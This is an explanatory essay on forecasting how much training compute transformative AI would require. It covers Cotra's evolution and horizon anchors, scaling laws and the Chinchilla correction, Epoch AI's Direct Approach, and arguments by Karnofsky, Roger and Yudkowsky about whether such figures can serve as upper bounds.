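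The comparison with people may also fail for biological processes outside the brain. The Santa Fe Institute claims that the biosphere as a whole computes orders of magnitude more efficiently than current supercomputers. This includes the chemistry of cells, which may do more computation per joule than a brain does. Ahuja and Schmidt say that their conversion "might be fundamentally flawed". The conversion also doesn't settle how much compute it would take to simulate the environment, because a computer can use much more energy to simulate a process than the process itself used.

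### Doing better than natural selection

None of these corrections account for how wasteful evolution was. Cotra points out that animal populations depend on food and space, and are larger than anyone trying to save computation would choose. Survival is also a very noisy test of intelligence, since a flood may kill a clever animal and spare a stupid one. Researchers could test directly for the behaviour they want and get a cleaner result from fewer simulated animals.

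Shulman and Bostrom add that natural selection was not selecting specifically for intelligence. A larger brain uses more energy and takes longer to mature, and where most animals die young, they have little time to benefit from learning. Much of the selection acted on other traits, such as those involved in the coevolution of immune systems and parasites, and the same lethal mutations kept recurring. Evolution also had to produce the chemistry that powers cells, which researchers can skip because computers run on electricity. Shulman and Bostrom write that the savings from avoiding all this could be "5 or 10 or 25 orders of magnitude", and they see no good way to narrow that range.

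Modern training methods may reduce the compute needed further. Evolution tries random changes and keeps what survives, whereas current training calculates which way to adjust each parameter. The AI researcher Marius Hobbhahn considers evolutionary search so inefficient by comparison that he would cut the anchor's weight from 10 to 3 per cent.

Some direct evidence suggests that machines need less computation than evolution used. By Cotra's count, AlphaStar's entire training used less computation than animal brains perform in one second. If researchers were no better than evolution, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as the first tiny animals with neurons. Ahuja and Schmidt make the same comparison with GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, whose training took about 2e25 FLOP, or what animal brains perform in two seconds. These comparisons somewhat overstate the machines' efficiency,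 because people designed both systems and wrote the text GPT-4 learned from, which is help that evolution did not have.

Cotra nevertheless left her median at 1e41. She suspected that she had undercounted in other ways, for instance by leaving out the precursors of neurons, or the compute needed to simulate DNA in animals with very small brains. Not subtracting the savings was an "easy fudge" to make up for this. The fudge may well be the right size, but she spent less time on this anchor than on any other, and nobody has shown that the two errors cancel.

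### Whether the Earth was lucky

Every estimate so far uses the history of a planet where intelligence did evolve. Shulman and Bostrom consider the possibility that this almost never happens. In their extreme case, human-like intelligence evolves on only one in 10^1000 planets with life. The people on that planet would still find that intelligence had evolved on their own planet, just as they would if it evolved on every planet with life. This is an observation selection effect, because planets where intelligence doesn't evolve have nobody to observe them.

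This selection effect matters for the bound because a re-run of evolution would be a typical attempt, and the one that produced us may not have been. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, researchers should expect to need 1/p attempts, or 1e41/p FLOP in total. A probability of one in ten raises the bound by only one order of magnitude, but a probability of one in 10^1000 makes it too high to be useful.

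Philosophers disagree about whether our own existence is evidence that intelligence evolves easily. Suppose that a coin toss decides whether ten people exist or a thousand, and you know only that you are one of them. Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were a random member of whatever group of observers exists, so both outcomes remain equally likely. Under the self-indication assumption, your existence is evidence that there are more people, so the thousand become 100 times as likely as the ten. The self-indication assumption therefore makes it almost certain that intelligence evolves fairly easily, because there would then be vastly more people like us. Shulman and Bostrom note that some will object to reaching such a strong conclusion after looking at almost no evidence. Under the self-sampling assumption, the mere fact that we evolved isn't evidence either way.

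We were bound to find intelligence among our own ancestors, so its evolution in other lineages is more informative. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses independently evolved large nervous systems, memory and tool use. Crows, which split from us about 300 million years ago, also make tools, and one captive crow bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food. Elephants are a third example of intelligence evolving separately from ours. Evolving an animal this intelligent from a simple worm therefore probably doesn't take extraordinary luck.

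This argument doesn't rule out luck before the common ancestor or after octopus-level intelligence. In a set of slides, Shulman allows that the ancestor's nervous system may have been a rare development that was unusually easy to extend, or that the step from crow or chimpanzee to human may be the hard one. Nervous systems that share that origin can't count as independent successes. Researchers already have artificial neurons, so they might not need to repeat that luck, unless real neurons do something important that artificial ones don't. The lack of other animals with human-level intelligence is only weak evidence that the last step is hard, because the first species to reach that level may prevent others from following.

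Erdil raised the same problem for Cotra's anchor in *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*. In reply, the AI researcher John Schulman argued that many separate attempts are much less useful than one longer attempt. By this argument, if intelligence evolves on only one planet in N, reproducing it should take less than N times the computation done on one planet.

Erdil then quantified this using a model by the economist Robin Hanson, in which intelligence needs several hard steps, each of which would normally take much longer than a planet lasts. The chance of completing any one step is roughly proportional to the time available, T, so the chance of completing k steps in a row is proportional to T^k. Hanson's model suggests that about one planet in 1e20 succeeds within ten billion years. Raising that chance to roughly even would take 10^(20/k) times as long.

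This correction adds two OOMs to the compute estimate with ten hard steps, nearly seven with three, and 20 with one. It shrinks as the number of hard steps grows because extra time helps with every step at once. Ahuja and Schmidt summarise Erdil's allowance as up to six OOMs, which would put the anchor as high as 1e47 FLOP.

The correction for luck may also be zero. In Hanson's model, the hard steps that a successful planet has passed should be spread fairly evenly over its history, about 300 million years apart. Apes turned into humans far faster than that, so the change probably wasn't a hard step. If the abilities that matter for general intelligence all appeared in the last 10 million years, as Erdil suggests, the anchor needs no correction. This conclusion depends on both Hanson's model and Erdil's suggestion, and Erdil himself remained unsure.

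### What 1e41 can and cannot cap

The corrections differ greatly in size and in how well they can be supported. The rows marked "arithmetic" combine figures from the sources above.

| Correction | Source | Change | Result (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: brains only | Cotra | – | 1e41 |
| Electrically realistic worm neurons | Arithmetic, with costs from Shulman and Bostrom | Up 4–5 OOMs | 4e45 |
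| One shared environment | Sempere; Ahuja and Schmidt | Negligible | 1e41 |
| A Minecraft-quality world for each worm | Arithmetic | Up nearly 8 OOMs | 5e48 |
| Bodies and their link to the environment | Lin | Up, no figure | – |
| Search over architectures | Lin | Up, no figure | – |
| Every atom | *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* | Up 19 OOMs | 1e60 |
| Energy ceiling | Erdil | Up 4 OOMs | 1e45 |
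| Sunlight at the body's efficiency | Ahuja and Schmidt | Down less than 1 OOM | 2e40 |
| Sunlight at the brain's efficiency | Ahuja and Schmidt | Down less than 1 OOM | 6e40 |
| Luck across planets | Erdil | Up 0–6 OOMs | 1e41–1e47 |
| Avoiding evolution's waste | Shulman and Bostrom | Down, perhaps 5, 10 or 25 OOMs | 1e36 or less |
| Better search methods | Hobbhahn | Down, no figure | – |

The compute needed to re-run evolution is a hard upper bound only if the simulated neurons are detailed enough, the estimate includes an adequate environment, researchers can search at least as well as natural selection over designs that include an intelligent one, and the Earth wasn't unusually lucky. Even then, 1e41 would not be a hard bound, because it is a central estimate and the true total for the brains alone may be higher. That total is about 1e47 if we assume 1e22 worms, electrically realistic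 neurons and a full billion years.

Someone who gives each of the four premises an independent 90 per cent chance of holding should give all four together about a 66 per cent chance. The chance that the bound fails may be lower than the remaining 34 per cent, because savings in compute may outweigh the omission of an environment, and a route to TAI that needs less compute may work even if a re-run of evolution wouldn't. Cotra puts the probability that TAI needs more compute than this anchor at about 10 per cent.

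Neural computation alone therefore can't give a firm upper bound on the compute needed to repeat evolution. It can serve as a soft bound for someone who expects the savings to be at least as large as everything the count leaves out. That expectation is reasonable, though nobody has measured either quantity. Someone worried about the environment or luck can add six or eight OOMs and still have a bound. Extra compute doesn't address Lin's objection about architectures, because a search that cannot reach an intelligent design will fail whether it uses 1e41 or 1e60 FLOP. Whether existing methods can reach one is a question about machine learning, on which biology provides little evidence.

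## Estimates extrapolated from machine learning

Researchers can also estimate the compute requirement from existing AI systems. They train models of many sizes, measure how quickly the models improve, and extend the trend until it reaches a system good enough for TAI. Choosing that point is difficult. Cotra puts it at a network that does about ten times as much computation as the brain. *Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (Barnett and Besiroglu, 2023) puts it where an expert can no longer tell a model's scientific papers from those written by humans.

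### Scaling laws

An autoregressive language model predicts the next token of a text from the tokens before it. Researchers score its predictions by the loss, which is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Better predictions mean a lower loss. A model with a loss of 2 gives the right token a typical probability of e^−2, or about 14 per cent.

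A scaling law is a formula that relates the loss to the size of the model and the amount of training data. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and fitted the formula

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters on the right are constants. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and infinite data, because even a perfect predictor can't know which of several reasonable words a writer will choose. The other two terms are power laws, which shrink by the same proportion every time N or D doubles. With Hoffmann's constants, doubling the number of parameters cuts the second term by about 21 per cent. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) compares the size of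 the model to the aperture of a telescope and the amount of data to the exposure time, since more of one can partly make up for less of the other.

Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND FLOP, so a developer with a fixed compute budget has to choose between a larger model and more data. An earlier scaling law by Kaplan and colleagues implied that a developer with ten times the compute should train a model 5.5 times as large on only 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and data should each grow by a little over three times. They tested this by training a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher. Chinchilla had a quarter of Gopher's 280 billion parameters but was trained on more than four times as many tokens as Gopher's 300 billion, and it did better on a wide range of tests.

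Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became a common rule of thumb. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains why the best ratio hardly changes as compute budgets grow. If the exponents a and b are about equal, the returns to extra parameters and extra data diminish at about the same rate, so both should grow in the same proportion.

### Cotra's neural-network anchors

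Cotra gives most weight to three anchors that assume a transformative model is an ordinary neural network, much larger than those of 2020. All three use the formula

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α.

F is the computation the model performs per second of its own experience. Cotra sets it at about 1e16 FLOP, ten times her central figure for the brain. The model has P parameters and needs K × P^α training examples. H, the effective horizon length, is the number of seconds of experience each example takes.

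Cotra derives P from F, using the 1 to 100 FLOP that typical networks perform per parameter each time they run. She thinks a transformative model would have to run 0.1 to 10 times a second to match human speed, since people speak about 2.5 words a second and the fastest react in about 100 milliseconds. These ranges give 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second. She uses about 30, which makes P about 3e14, close to the number of synapses in the brain.

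In one of her examples Cotra uses K = 1,700 and α = 0.8. With those values, the model needs

1,700 × (3e14)^0.8 ≈ 6.5e14 examples,

or about two per parameter. If each example lasts 32 seconds, training takes 1e16 × 32 × 6.5e14, or about 2e32 FLOP. If each lasts a year, or 3.2e7 seconds, the same model with the same number of examples takes about 2e38.

Cotra was unsure about the horizon, so she divided the range from one second to 1e9 seconds into three bands of three orders of magnitude and made each band an anchor.

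| Anchor | Range of H | Middle of the range | Formula with central values (FLOP) | Cotra's median (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 1 second to 17 minutes | 32 seconds | 2e32 | 1e31 |
| Medium horizon | 17 minutes to 12 days | 9 hours | 2e35 | 3e34 |
| Long horizon | 12 days to 32 years | 1 year | 2e38 | 1e38 |

Her medians come from a probability distribution for each input, so they differ from the product of the central values. The short-horizon median is about a twentieth of that product. But the horizon accounts for six of the seven orders of magnitude between her lowest and highest medians.

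Because larger models also need more data, a tenfold error in the brain figure, F, changes the compute requirement about 60-fold when α = 0.8. The same error would change a simple lifetime total only tenfold.

### How long a lesson has to be

*Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, by a researcher at Epoch AI, compares balancing a pole on your hand with running a company. The pole starts to fall within a second of a mistake, while the effects of a bad business decision may take months or years to show. If training compute is proportional to the length of this feedback loop, training a model to run a company could take up to eight orders of magnitude more compute than training a model of the same size to balance a pole.

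Cotra argues for long horizons on the grounds that a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a human does. The usual training procedure can't teach skills that efficiently, so researchers would have to train the model to be a good learner, which she calls meta-learning. As in her genome anchor, finding out which of two models learns better might take as long as an animal's generation.

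She also lists several ways around the problem. A model can imitate human experts, or people can reward behaviour that they expect to be useful later, as parents do when they praise a child for doing homework. Researchers can also train a model to take short steps of reasoning, combine many steps into a long chain, and then train the model to produce the chain's conclusion directly. AlphaZero, which plays board games, learned similarly from its own searches.

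Sometimes the long-horizon part of a task is very simple. In one of Cotra's examples, a simulated body has to learn how to walk, which is hard but gives quick feedback, and which direction to walk in, which gives feedback only after 10,000 steps. The direction is a single fact, so learning it takes very few long examples. If one example in 10,000 is long, the average length is only about two steps. OpenAI's Dota 2 system seems to have benefited from this. Cotra puts a typical game at about 20 minutes, but the system learned to play very well with a horizon of only about two minutes, because its skill in fights made up for mediocre strategy.

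The average horizon is very sensitive to how many long examples the data includes. Cotra considers a mixture of horizons from one second to 1e9 seconds in which a fixed fraction of the data goes to the shortest, the same fraction of what is left goes to the next, and so on. Lowering that fraction from 80 per cent to 20 per cent raises the average horizon from 15 minutes to 4.4 years and multiplies training compute by about 150,000.

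Some experimental evidence supports treating the horizon as a multiplier. Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, studied models that learn by trial and error from rewards. In a toy task based on images of handwritten digits, a longer horizon mostly changed the scaling law's constant multiplier rather than its exponent. Cotra assumed this structure, though a toy task can't show what H would be for science or management.

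*Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* tentatively concludes that the formula can't give useful estimates for TAI, because nobody knows how to measure the horizon length, H, for the relevant tasks, and a naive guess is probably too high. For example, someone learning to run a company gets much of the useful feedback long before the company succeeds or fails. Developers can also do most of the training on short tasks and then a little on long ones, roughly as they do for language models. The hypothesis might still work with a separate compute estimate for each phase of training, but the paper doesn't test this.

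This horizon, H, measures the experience behind each training signal. It differs from the "time horizon" measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, which is the length of the tasks a finished model can do. Astral Codex Ten treats Cotra's short anchor as ruled out because models can already do tasks that take people an hour. But a model trained mainly to predict one token at a time may still be able to do such tasks. Its success suggests that training with a short horizon can teach a model to do long tasks, which is evidence for a low H.

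The longest horizon Cotra considers, 1e9 seconds, gives about 6e39 FLOP with her other central values. This is an upper bound only if researchers could run such training. With 6.5e14 examples lasting up to 32 years each, the model would have to run thousands of times faster than a person, and people could take part in only a tiny fraction of the examples. The rest would have to take place in a simulation that teaches the right skills, and nobody knows how to build one.

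### What an exponent near 1 does

Kaplan's scaling law implies that α, the exponent relating training data to model size, is about 0.35, since a model 5.5 times as large needs only 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann's implies that α is about 1. Cotra's value of 0.8 lies between the two.

If α rises from 0.8 to 1, K must fall below 1,700 for the formula to still fit models that researchers have already trained. Leaving K at 1,700 would wrongly increase the number of examples nearly 800-fold. At Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter, counting each token as one example, a model with 3e14 parameters needs 6e15 examples. That is nine times as many as Cotra's formula gives, so the compute requirement rises by about one order of magnitude, to 2e33 FLOP for the 32-second horizon and 2e39 FLOP for the one-year horizon.

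For ordinary text prediction, the horizon is a single token, and the rule 6ND gives the compute directly:

6 × 3e14 × 6e15 ≈ 1e31 FLOP.

This happens to equal Cotra's short-horizon median. Someone who thinks predicting text teaches a model nearly everything it needs to be transformative could take it as a central estimate for a model of this size.

Reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method that Hilton and colleagues studied, is less predictable. The survey *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* (2025) reports that the best model size grows in proportion to compute raised to a power between 0.4 and 0.8, depending on the task. The remaining compute goes to more experience, so α would range from 1.5 down to 0.25. If this held from a billion parameters to 3e14, experience would grow by between about 1.4 and 8 OOMs. Some of this variation is probably measurement error. *Revisiting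 the Horizon Length Hypothesis* notes that expert teams got the exponent for language wrong before Chinchilla, and still gives more than even odds that the true value of α is 1. But if TAI requires a lot of reinforcement learning, a bound based on the Chinchilla ratio could be several OOMs too low.

### The Direct Approach

Barnett and Besiroglu wanted a method that doesn't depend on the brain. Their method, which Epoch AI calls the Direct Approach, is based on a hypothetical judge who reads a text token by token and tries to work out whether a human or a model wrote it. The model's k-performance is the average number of tokens the judge needs to be reasonably sure. The same idea works for chess, with moves instead of tokens. If a grandmaster needs 250 moves on average to tell a model's play from another grandmaster's, few games last long enough to tell them apart, and the model is probably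 about as good as a grandmaster.

The method assumes that a model is competent at a task if an expert can't distinguish its work from that of competent people. But an expert may also be able to distinguish a competent model's work. Barnett points out in *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI* that a model can be easy to recognise because it performs better than any human.

The loss determines how quickly the judge can decide. An ideal judge knows the probability of each token under both the human and the model. On average, each token adds L − E to the evidence for the right answer. This difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's predictions are from the true probabilities.

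If the judge starts with even odds and stops at 90 per cent confidence, or odds of nine to one, the total evidence has to reach ln 9, about 2.2, in one direction or the other. The judge stops at the wrong answer one time in ten, so the average evidence for the right answer is 0.9 × 2.2 − 0.1 × 2.2, or about 1.76. The ideal judge therefore needs about 1.76/(L − E) tokens.

A human judge misses most of the evidence. Barnett and Besiroglu assume that people need s times as many tokens as the ideal judge, where s is the "slowdown", so

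k = 1.76 × s / (L − E).

Halving L − E therefore doubles the length of text that can pass, a relation that *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* also uses.

Epoch AI chose scientific papers as the task because AI that could do research cheaply would probably be transformative. A typical paper has about 5,600 tokens. To estimate the slowdown, Epoch AI polled its own staff, whose median answer was 53.1.

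### A worked example

For a paper of 5,600 tokens to pass, L − E has to fall to

1.76 × 53.1 / 5,600 ≈ 0.0167.

Chinchilla's loss was much further from the irreducible loss, E. The difference was about 0.23 according to Hoffmann's formula, small enough for Chinchilla's text to fool the average expert for about 400 tokens, or 300 words.

The remaining step is to find the cheapest combination of N and D that reaches the target. At the minimum of 6ND, the two power-law terms share the difference as follows:

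A/N^a = (L − E) × b/(a + b) and B/D^b = (L − E) × a/(a + b).

Hoffmann's unrounded constants are A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.3392 and b = 0.2849. The first term must then be about 0.0076 and the second about 0.0091, which gives

N = (406.4/0.0076)^(1/0.3392) ≈ 9e13 parameters,

D = (410.7/0.0091)^(1/0.2849) ≈ 2e16 tokens,

C = 6ND ≈ 1e31 FLOP.

This again matches Cotra's short-horizon median, but the agreement means little, because a small change in the slowdown or the length of the text would eliminate it.

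The constants in Hoffmann's scaling law were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of Hoffmann's data points from a published graph and fitted the same formula to them. Hoffmann's fitting program had stopped too early, which one of the original authors confirmed. The reported uncertainty was also far too small. Uncertainty that small would have required about 600,000 training runs instead of a few hundred. Besiroglu and Barnett, another co-author of the correction, had earlier written the Direct Approach, which used Hoffmann's scaling law.

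The corrected constants are A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, a = 0.3478 and b = 0.3658. With these, the same paper requires only 5e13 parameters and 6e14 tokens, and the compute falls to 2e29 FLOP. A better fit to the same experiments has lowered the bound by nearly two orders of magnitude. At the computing price Epoch AI used for 2023, about 4e17 FLOP per dollar, the cost falls from roughly $30 trillion to $400 billion.

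### The judge decides the answer

The compute needed is sensitive to the judge and the length of the text. Either doubling the length or halving the slowdown multiplies the compute by about 90 with Hoffmann's constants and about 50 with the corrected ones. The table below shows how the compute varies with the slowdown for a 5,600-token paper.

| Slowdown | Where the figure comes from | Hoffmann's constants (FLOP) | Corrected constants (FLOP) |
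|---|---|---|---|
| 290 | Poll, 85th percentile | 2e26 | 1e25 |
| 53.1 | Poll, median | 1e31 | 2e29 |
| 9.84 | Poll, 15th percentile | 6e35 | 2e33 |
| 1 | Ideal judge | 2e42 | 8e38 |

The lowest figure is already refuted as a bound. GPT-4 used about 2e25 FLOP and was not transformative.

The length matters as much. Epoch AI's 80 per cent range runs from 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, which corresponds to 1e28 to 2e41 FLOP with the median slowdown and Hoffmann's constants. The Direct Approach has fewer inputs than Cotra's model, but its results span about as wide a range.

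Barnett and Besiroglu propose an experiment that would measure the slowdown. Volunteers would reveal a text one word at a time, stop when they were 90 per cent sure who wrote it, and earn more for being quick and for judging their own confidence accurately. The researchers could then compare the volunteers with the ideal judge. Barnett and Besiroglu also suggest testing the whole method on noughts and crosses, chess and Go, where the compute needed for expert play is already on record. As of 2023, they had not run the experiment or tested the method on these games.

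Nuño Sempere, in his *Review of Epoch’s Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023), doubts that a constant slowdown describes how people update. If judges knew they were updating 50 times too slowly, they could update faster. He thinks they probably also make mistakes, and sometimes read evidence for a machine as evidence for a human. This makes the compute figure harder to interpret, because a judge who consistently misreads the evidence may never reach the right answer, however long the text.

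A slow judge also weakens the argument that passing the test shows competence. If experts notice only one fifty-third of the evidence, a paper can pass with reasoning errors they missed. A high slowdown therefore lowers the bound and makes it less trustworthy. A safe bound requires a stricter judge, and with a slowdown of about 10, even the corrected constants give 2e33 FLOP.

### Why imitation might be more than enough

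Epoch AI calls its result a soft upper bound because researchers may find a way to automate good reasoning that takes less compute than training a model to copy people. Passing the test is also harder than doing economically useful research, because a model has to reproduce a scientist's phrasing and typical mistakes as well as the science, and it fails if it writes noticeably better than people do.

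Epoch AI thinks the bound is probably no more than a few orders of magnitude above the true requirement, if language models like today's remain the dominant approach. Its forecasting model therefore moves every figure two-sevenths of the way towards 1e25 FLOP on a log scale, so 1e32 becomes 1e30. This may be a reasonable way to turn a bound into a prediction, but the fraction has no derivation, and the upper bound is the figure before this adjustment.

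### What text leaves out

Imitation can also fall short because a scientific paper records the results of an investigation but omits most of the work, such as failed experiments and the discovery of faulty equipment. A model could learn to write convincing papers without learning to get true results. A judge who repeated the experiments would notice, but repeating them is slow and expensive, and the slowdown factor is based on the assumption that judges miss most of the evidence anyway.

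The loss is also an average over all tokens. Most tokens in a paper are fairly routine, and the argument depends on only a few. A model could therefore reduce its average loss by getting better at routine tokens while still getting some of the important ones wrong. The Direct Approach would count this as progress towards TAI.

The scaling law comes from internet text, and scientific writing may follow a different one, as Epoch AI acknowledges. Its *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* argues that skills transfer fairly well between intellectual tasks, since large language models do well on many of them with little specialised training. It also cites Owen (2023), who found that average scores on broad collections of tests can be predicted fairly well from the loss. Transfer to robotics may be much harder, but a model limited to intellectual work could still have an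 enormous effect, since nearly 40 per cent of American jobs can be done entirely remotely. The evidence on transfer and test scores gives good reasons to think that lower loss brings broader ability, but it doesn't show that the target loss is low enough for original research.

### Whether the curves continue

The worked example with Hoffmann's constants requires a model more than 5,000 times as large as any in the fitted data. It also assumes that the loss keeps approaching E along the same curve. Scaling laws have mostly held so far, but the Direct Approach requires them to hold with unusual precision when the loss is very close to E.

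Besiroglu and colleagues estimate E, the loss at which the curve levels off, at 1.8172 with a standard error of 0.03. That uncertainty is larger than the margin the model has to reach, since its loss must come within 0.0167 of the true entropy of text, the loss that a perfect predictor would have. If this kind of model could never get closer than 0.03 to the true entropy, the average expert would detect it after about 3,100 tokens, a little over half a paper, no matter how much compute went into training. Adding orders of magnitude to the compute estimate would then not make it a valid upper bound.

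Small changes in the curve also affect the bound. Hoffmann and colleagues noticed slight curvature in how the best model size grows with compute. Epoch AI allows for error by giving each exponent a standard deviation of 0.05. Lowering both exponents by that amount, with the other constants unchanged, would raise the bound by about six orders of magnitude.

The training data might run out as well. Chinchilla was trained on 1.4e12 tokens, and the worked example needs about 400 times as many with the corrected constants and 16,000 times as many with Hoffmann's. Epoch AI expected in 2023 that low-quality internet text could keep datasets growing until at least 2030 and possibly 2050. It also hoped that video, images and model-generated text could add to the supply. The scaling law assumes a steady supply of new text, so it might no longer apply if developers had to repeat data or use poor substitutes.

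### Reinforcement learning and compute at the time of use

Neither method accounts for much of what developers do after a model has learned to predict text. Astral Codex Ten identifies the spread of test-time compute around 2024 as one of only two breaks in the long-run trends. Test-time compute is the computation a finished model uses to work on a problem before answering. A model that can check and revise its work may need less training than one that has to write a convincing paper in a single pass, which supports treating both methods' estimates as upper bounds.

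Reinforcement learning could help in the same way, by rewarding a model for correct results instead of for sounding human. But it may also be essential, in which case the compute for imitation would cover only part of the training, and the rest would depend on the same uncertain exponents and horizons as Cotra's estimate.

According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), developers now deliberately train smaller models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, because a ratio of 20 minimises the loss for a given training budget but leaves out the cost of running the model. A real training run may therefore use more compute than it needs to reach its loss.

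Running costs would probably not prevent wide use of the models in the worked example. A network performs about two FLOP per parameter for each token, so the larger model, with 9e13 parameters, would need about 1e18 FLOP to write a paper. That would cost about $2.50 at Epoch AI's 2023 price if the chips ran at full efficiency. Even if the real cost were 100 times higher, it would be far less than a scientist's wages for the same work.

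## Whether a figure can bound without predicting

In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* (2021), Karnofsky finds Cotra's report useful for judging which beliefs about the arrival of TAI are hard to defend, though he agrees with most of what critics say about its weaknesses. Some of these critics see no reason to trust the report, because no company is likely to re-run evolution or to train one enormous network on lessons that each last a year.

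### Karnofsky's bounds on dates

Karnofsky contrasts Cotra's model with a climate model. Climate scientists try to include every major factor that could raise or lower the temperature, with a best guess for each, and so predict a particular temperature. Cotra leaves out already identifiable factors that will almost certainly matter. In her calculation, TAI comes from one brute-force training run, and compute is the only serious obstacle.

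He expects a messier process, where narrow AI systems first become useful for a few tasks and so attract money, attention and data on how people use them. The systems then take on broader parts of the economy, partly because researchers find better designs, until some combination of them automates enough research to be transformative. In this scenario, nobody ever trains a single model to do the hardest tasks by blind trial and error.

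Karnofsky bases his argument on what AI developers will be able to afford. Under Cotra's projections, developers in 2060 could pay for training runs with models ten times the size of a human brain, on tasks that take a massive amount of computation to attempt even once. They would also have had 40 years to find better algorithms and collect data. By 2100 they could afford as many computations as all animals in history have performed. Karnofsky asks himself how surprised he would be if TAI still hadn't arrived by then.

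| TAI by | His probability | Range he finds defensible | His main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10–50% | There may be enough compute, but several uncertain things have to go right |
| 2060 | 50% | 25–75% | Enough compute for the largest runs, and 40 years to solve other problems |
| 2100 | About 67% | 33–90% | Enough compute to match evolution, and 80 years |

Converting surprise into a probability takes some judgement. On most topics, he would translate "mildly surprised if it didn't happen" into a probability of 60 to 65 per cent. He lowers this to 50 per cent for 2060 because he thinks a claim this large carries a burden of proof, a reason unrelated to compute.

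Most of these figures bound probabilities rather than dates. The date by which transformative AI has a 50 per cent probability of arriving is a median, and 2100 is only a soft upper bound, with a probability of two in three. Cotra is more confident about compute, giving a probability of about 85 per cent that 1e41 FLOP would be enough. A bound on the date has to be weaker because the date depends on more than compute.

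The ranges are wide enough that two people who accept the argument could make very different plans. But anyone who confidently dismisses TAI, for example by giving it a 5 per cent chance by 2100, has to explain which obstacle would remain after 80 years of research with that much compute available.

### A version with two premises

Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, reduces Cotra's argument to two premises in *Simplified bio-anchors for upper bounds on AI timelines* (2023):

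- Compute will be the main bottleneck for developing human-level AI.
- AI laboratories will not be much less efficient than nature at converting compute into intelligence.

If both are true, laboratories will be able to build human-level AI once they have about as much compute as nature used to produce human brains, or sooner if they are more efficient than nature.

The amount of compute that nature used depends on where one starts counting. Roger estimates that a single human lifetime uses 1e23 to 1e25 FLOP. He counts the lifetimes in three stretches of evolutionary history to estimate the search that produced the genome. The fourth column below multiplies the number of lifetimes by 1e24 FLOP, the middle of his range for one person.

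| History | Generations × individuals | Lifetimes | Simple product (FLOP) | Roger's range (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent human history | 1,000 × 10,000 | 1e7 | 1e31 | 1e31–1e35 |
| Evolution of our species | 100,000 × 1 million | 1e11 | 1e35 | 1e35–1e39 |
| Evolution of mammals | 1 million × 1 billion | 1e15 | 1e39 | 1e39–1e43 |

Each range spans four orders of magnitude, two for uncertainty about the brain and two for how efficiently laboratories can imitate it. Roger describes the ranges as centred on the assumption that laboratories are as efficient as nature, but the simple product is at the bottom of each range. His figures are therefore on the high side, which is safer for an upper bound.

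The shorter histories are less reliable as upper bounds. A thousand generations ago, people already had brains much like ours, so a search that takes 1e31 FLOP would have to start from something researchers can't yet build. For an upper bound, the history has to start from a design that is already available. Someone who thinks researchers can match an early mammal could use the range for mammals, but anyone who doubts that has to go back to the first neurons, as Cotra did to reach 1e41 FLOP.

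Roger leaves out algorithmic progress, which seems odd in an argument about the future. His reason is easier to see with symbols. Let N be the compute nature used, g the factor by which today's algorithms are less efficient than nature, and a the factor by which algorithms improve before laboratories can afford N. The requirement at that time is

R = N × g / a.

If a laboratory got N tomorrow, Roger thinks today's algorithms would probably not be much worse than nature at using it, so g and a would both be close to 1. If laboratories instead have to wait 20 years for N, and algorithms become a million times more efficient in the meantime, he would expect today's algorithms to be much worse than nature, because nobody designed them for anything like that much compute. If they are a million times worse, the two factors cancel and the requirement is N again. A forecaster who assumed that today's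 algorithms match nature and also subtracted 20 years of progress would be too optimistic. Cotra told him she thought this was a reasonable assumption.

But nobody has measured g. If it were 1e10 and algorithms improved by only 1e6, laboratories would need 10,000 times as much compute as nature used. The efficiency premise now includes nearly everything people dispute about the evolution anchor, including whether a search with today's methods would work at all. Roger doesn't try to prove this premise. He says Cotra argues for it through many analogies, which are hard to summarise. His version is still useful because an opponent can see exactly which premise to dispute.

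### Yudkowsky's case against the comparison

Yudkowsky denies that nature's compute is relevant. His *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) is a dialogue he invented between himself and several forecasters, including Open Philanthropy, about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with general abilities like those of a human. In his view, engineers and evolution search for intelligence in such different ways that the compute needed for one search can't be used to estimate the compute needed for the other.

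He illustrates this with energy. Nobody would predict that AGI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, as a brain does, because we know too much about how differently brains and chips use energy. He argues that brains and AI systems also use computation very differently, and that comparing their FLOP seems more sensible only because we know so little about how either turns computation into thought.

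He also thinks that the compute requirement depends on how much is known about minds and algorithms. To predict when AGI will arrive, a forecaster would need to know how quickly that knowledge will grow, how much hardware AGI requires at each level of knowledge, and how much hardware will be available. Only the growth of hardware can be charted reliably.

Moravec ran into this problem when he predicted in 1988 that supercomputers would reach 1e13 operations per second, his estimate for the brain, by about 2010, and that human-level AI would follow at around the same time. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow. Yudkowsky's imaginary Moravec points out that even an error of three orders of magnitude would delay the date by only ten years.

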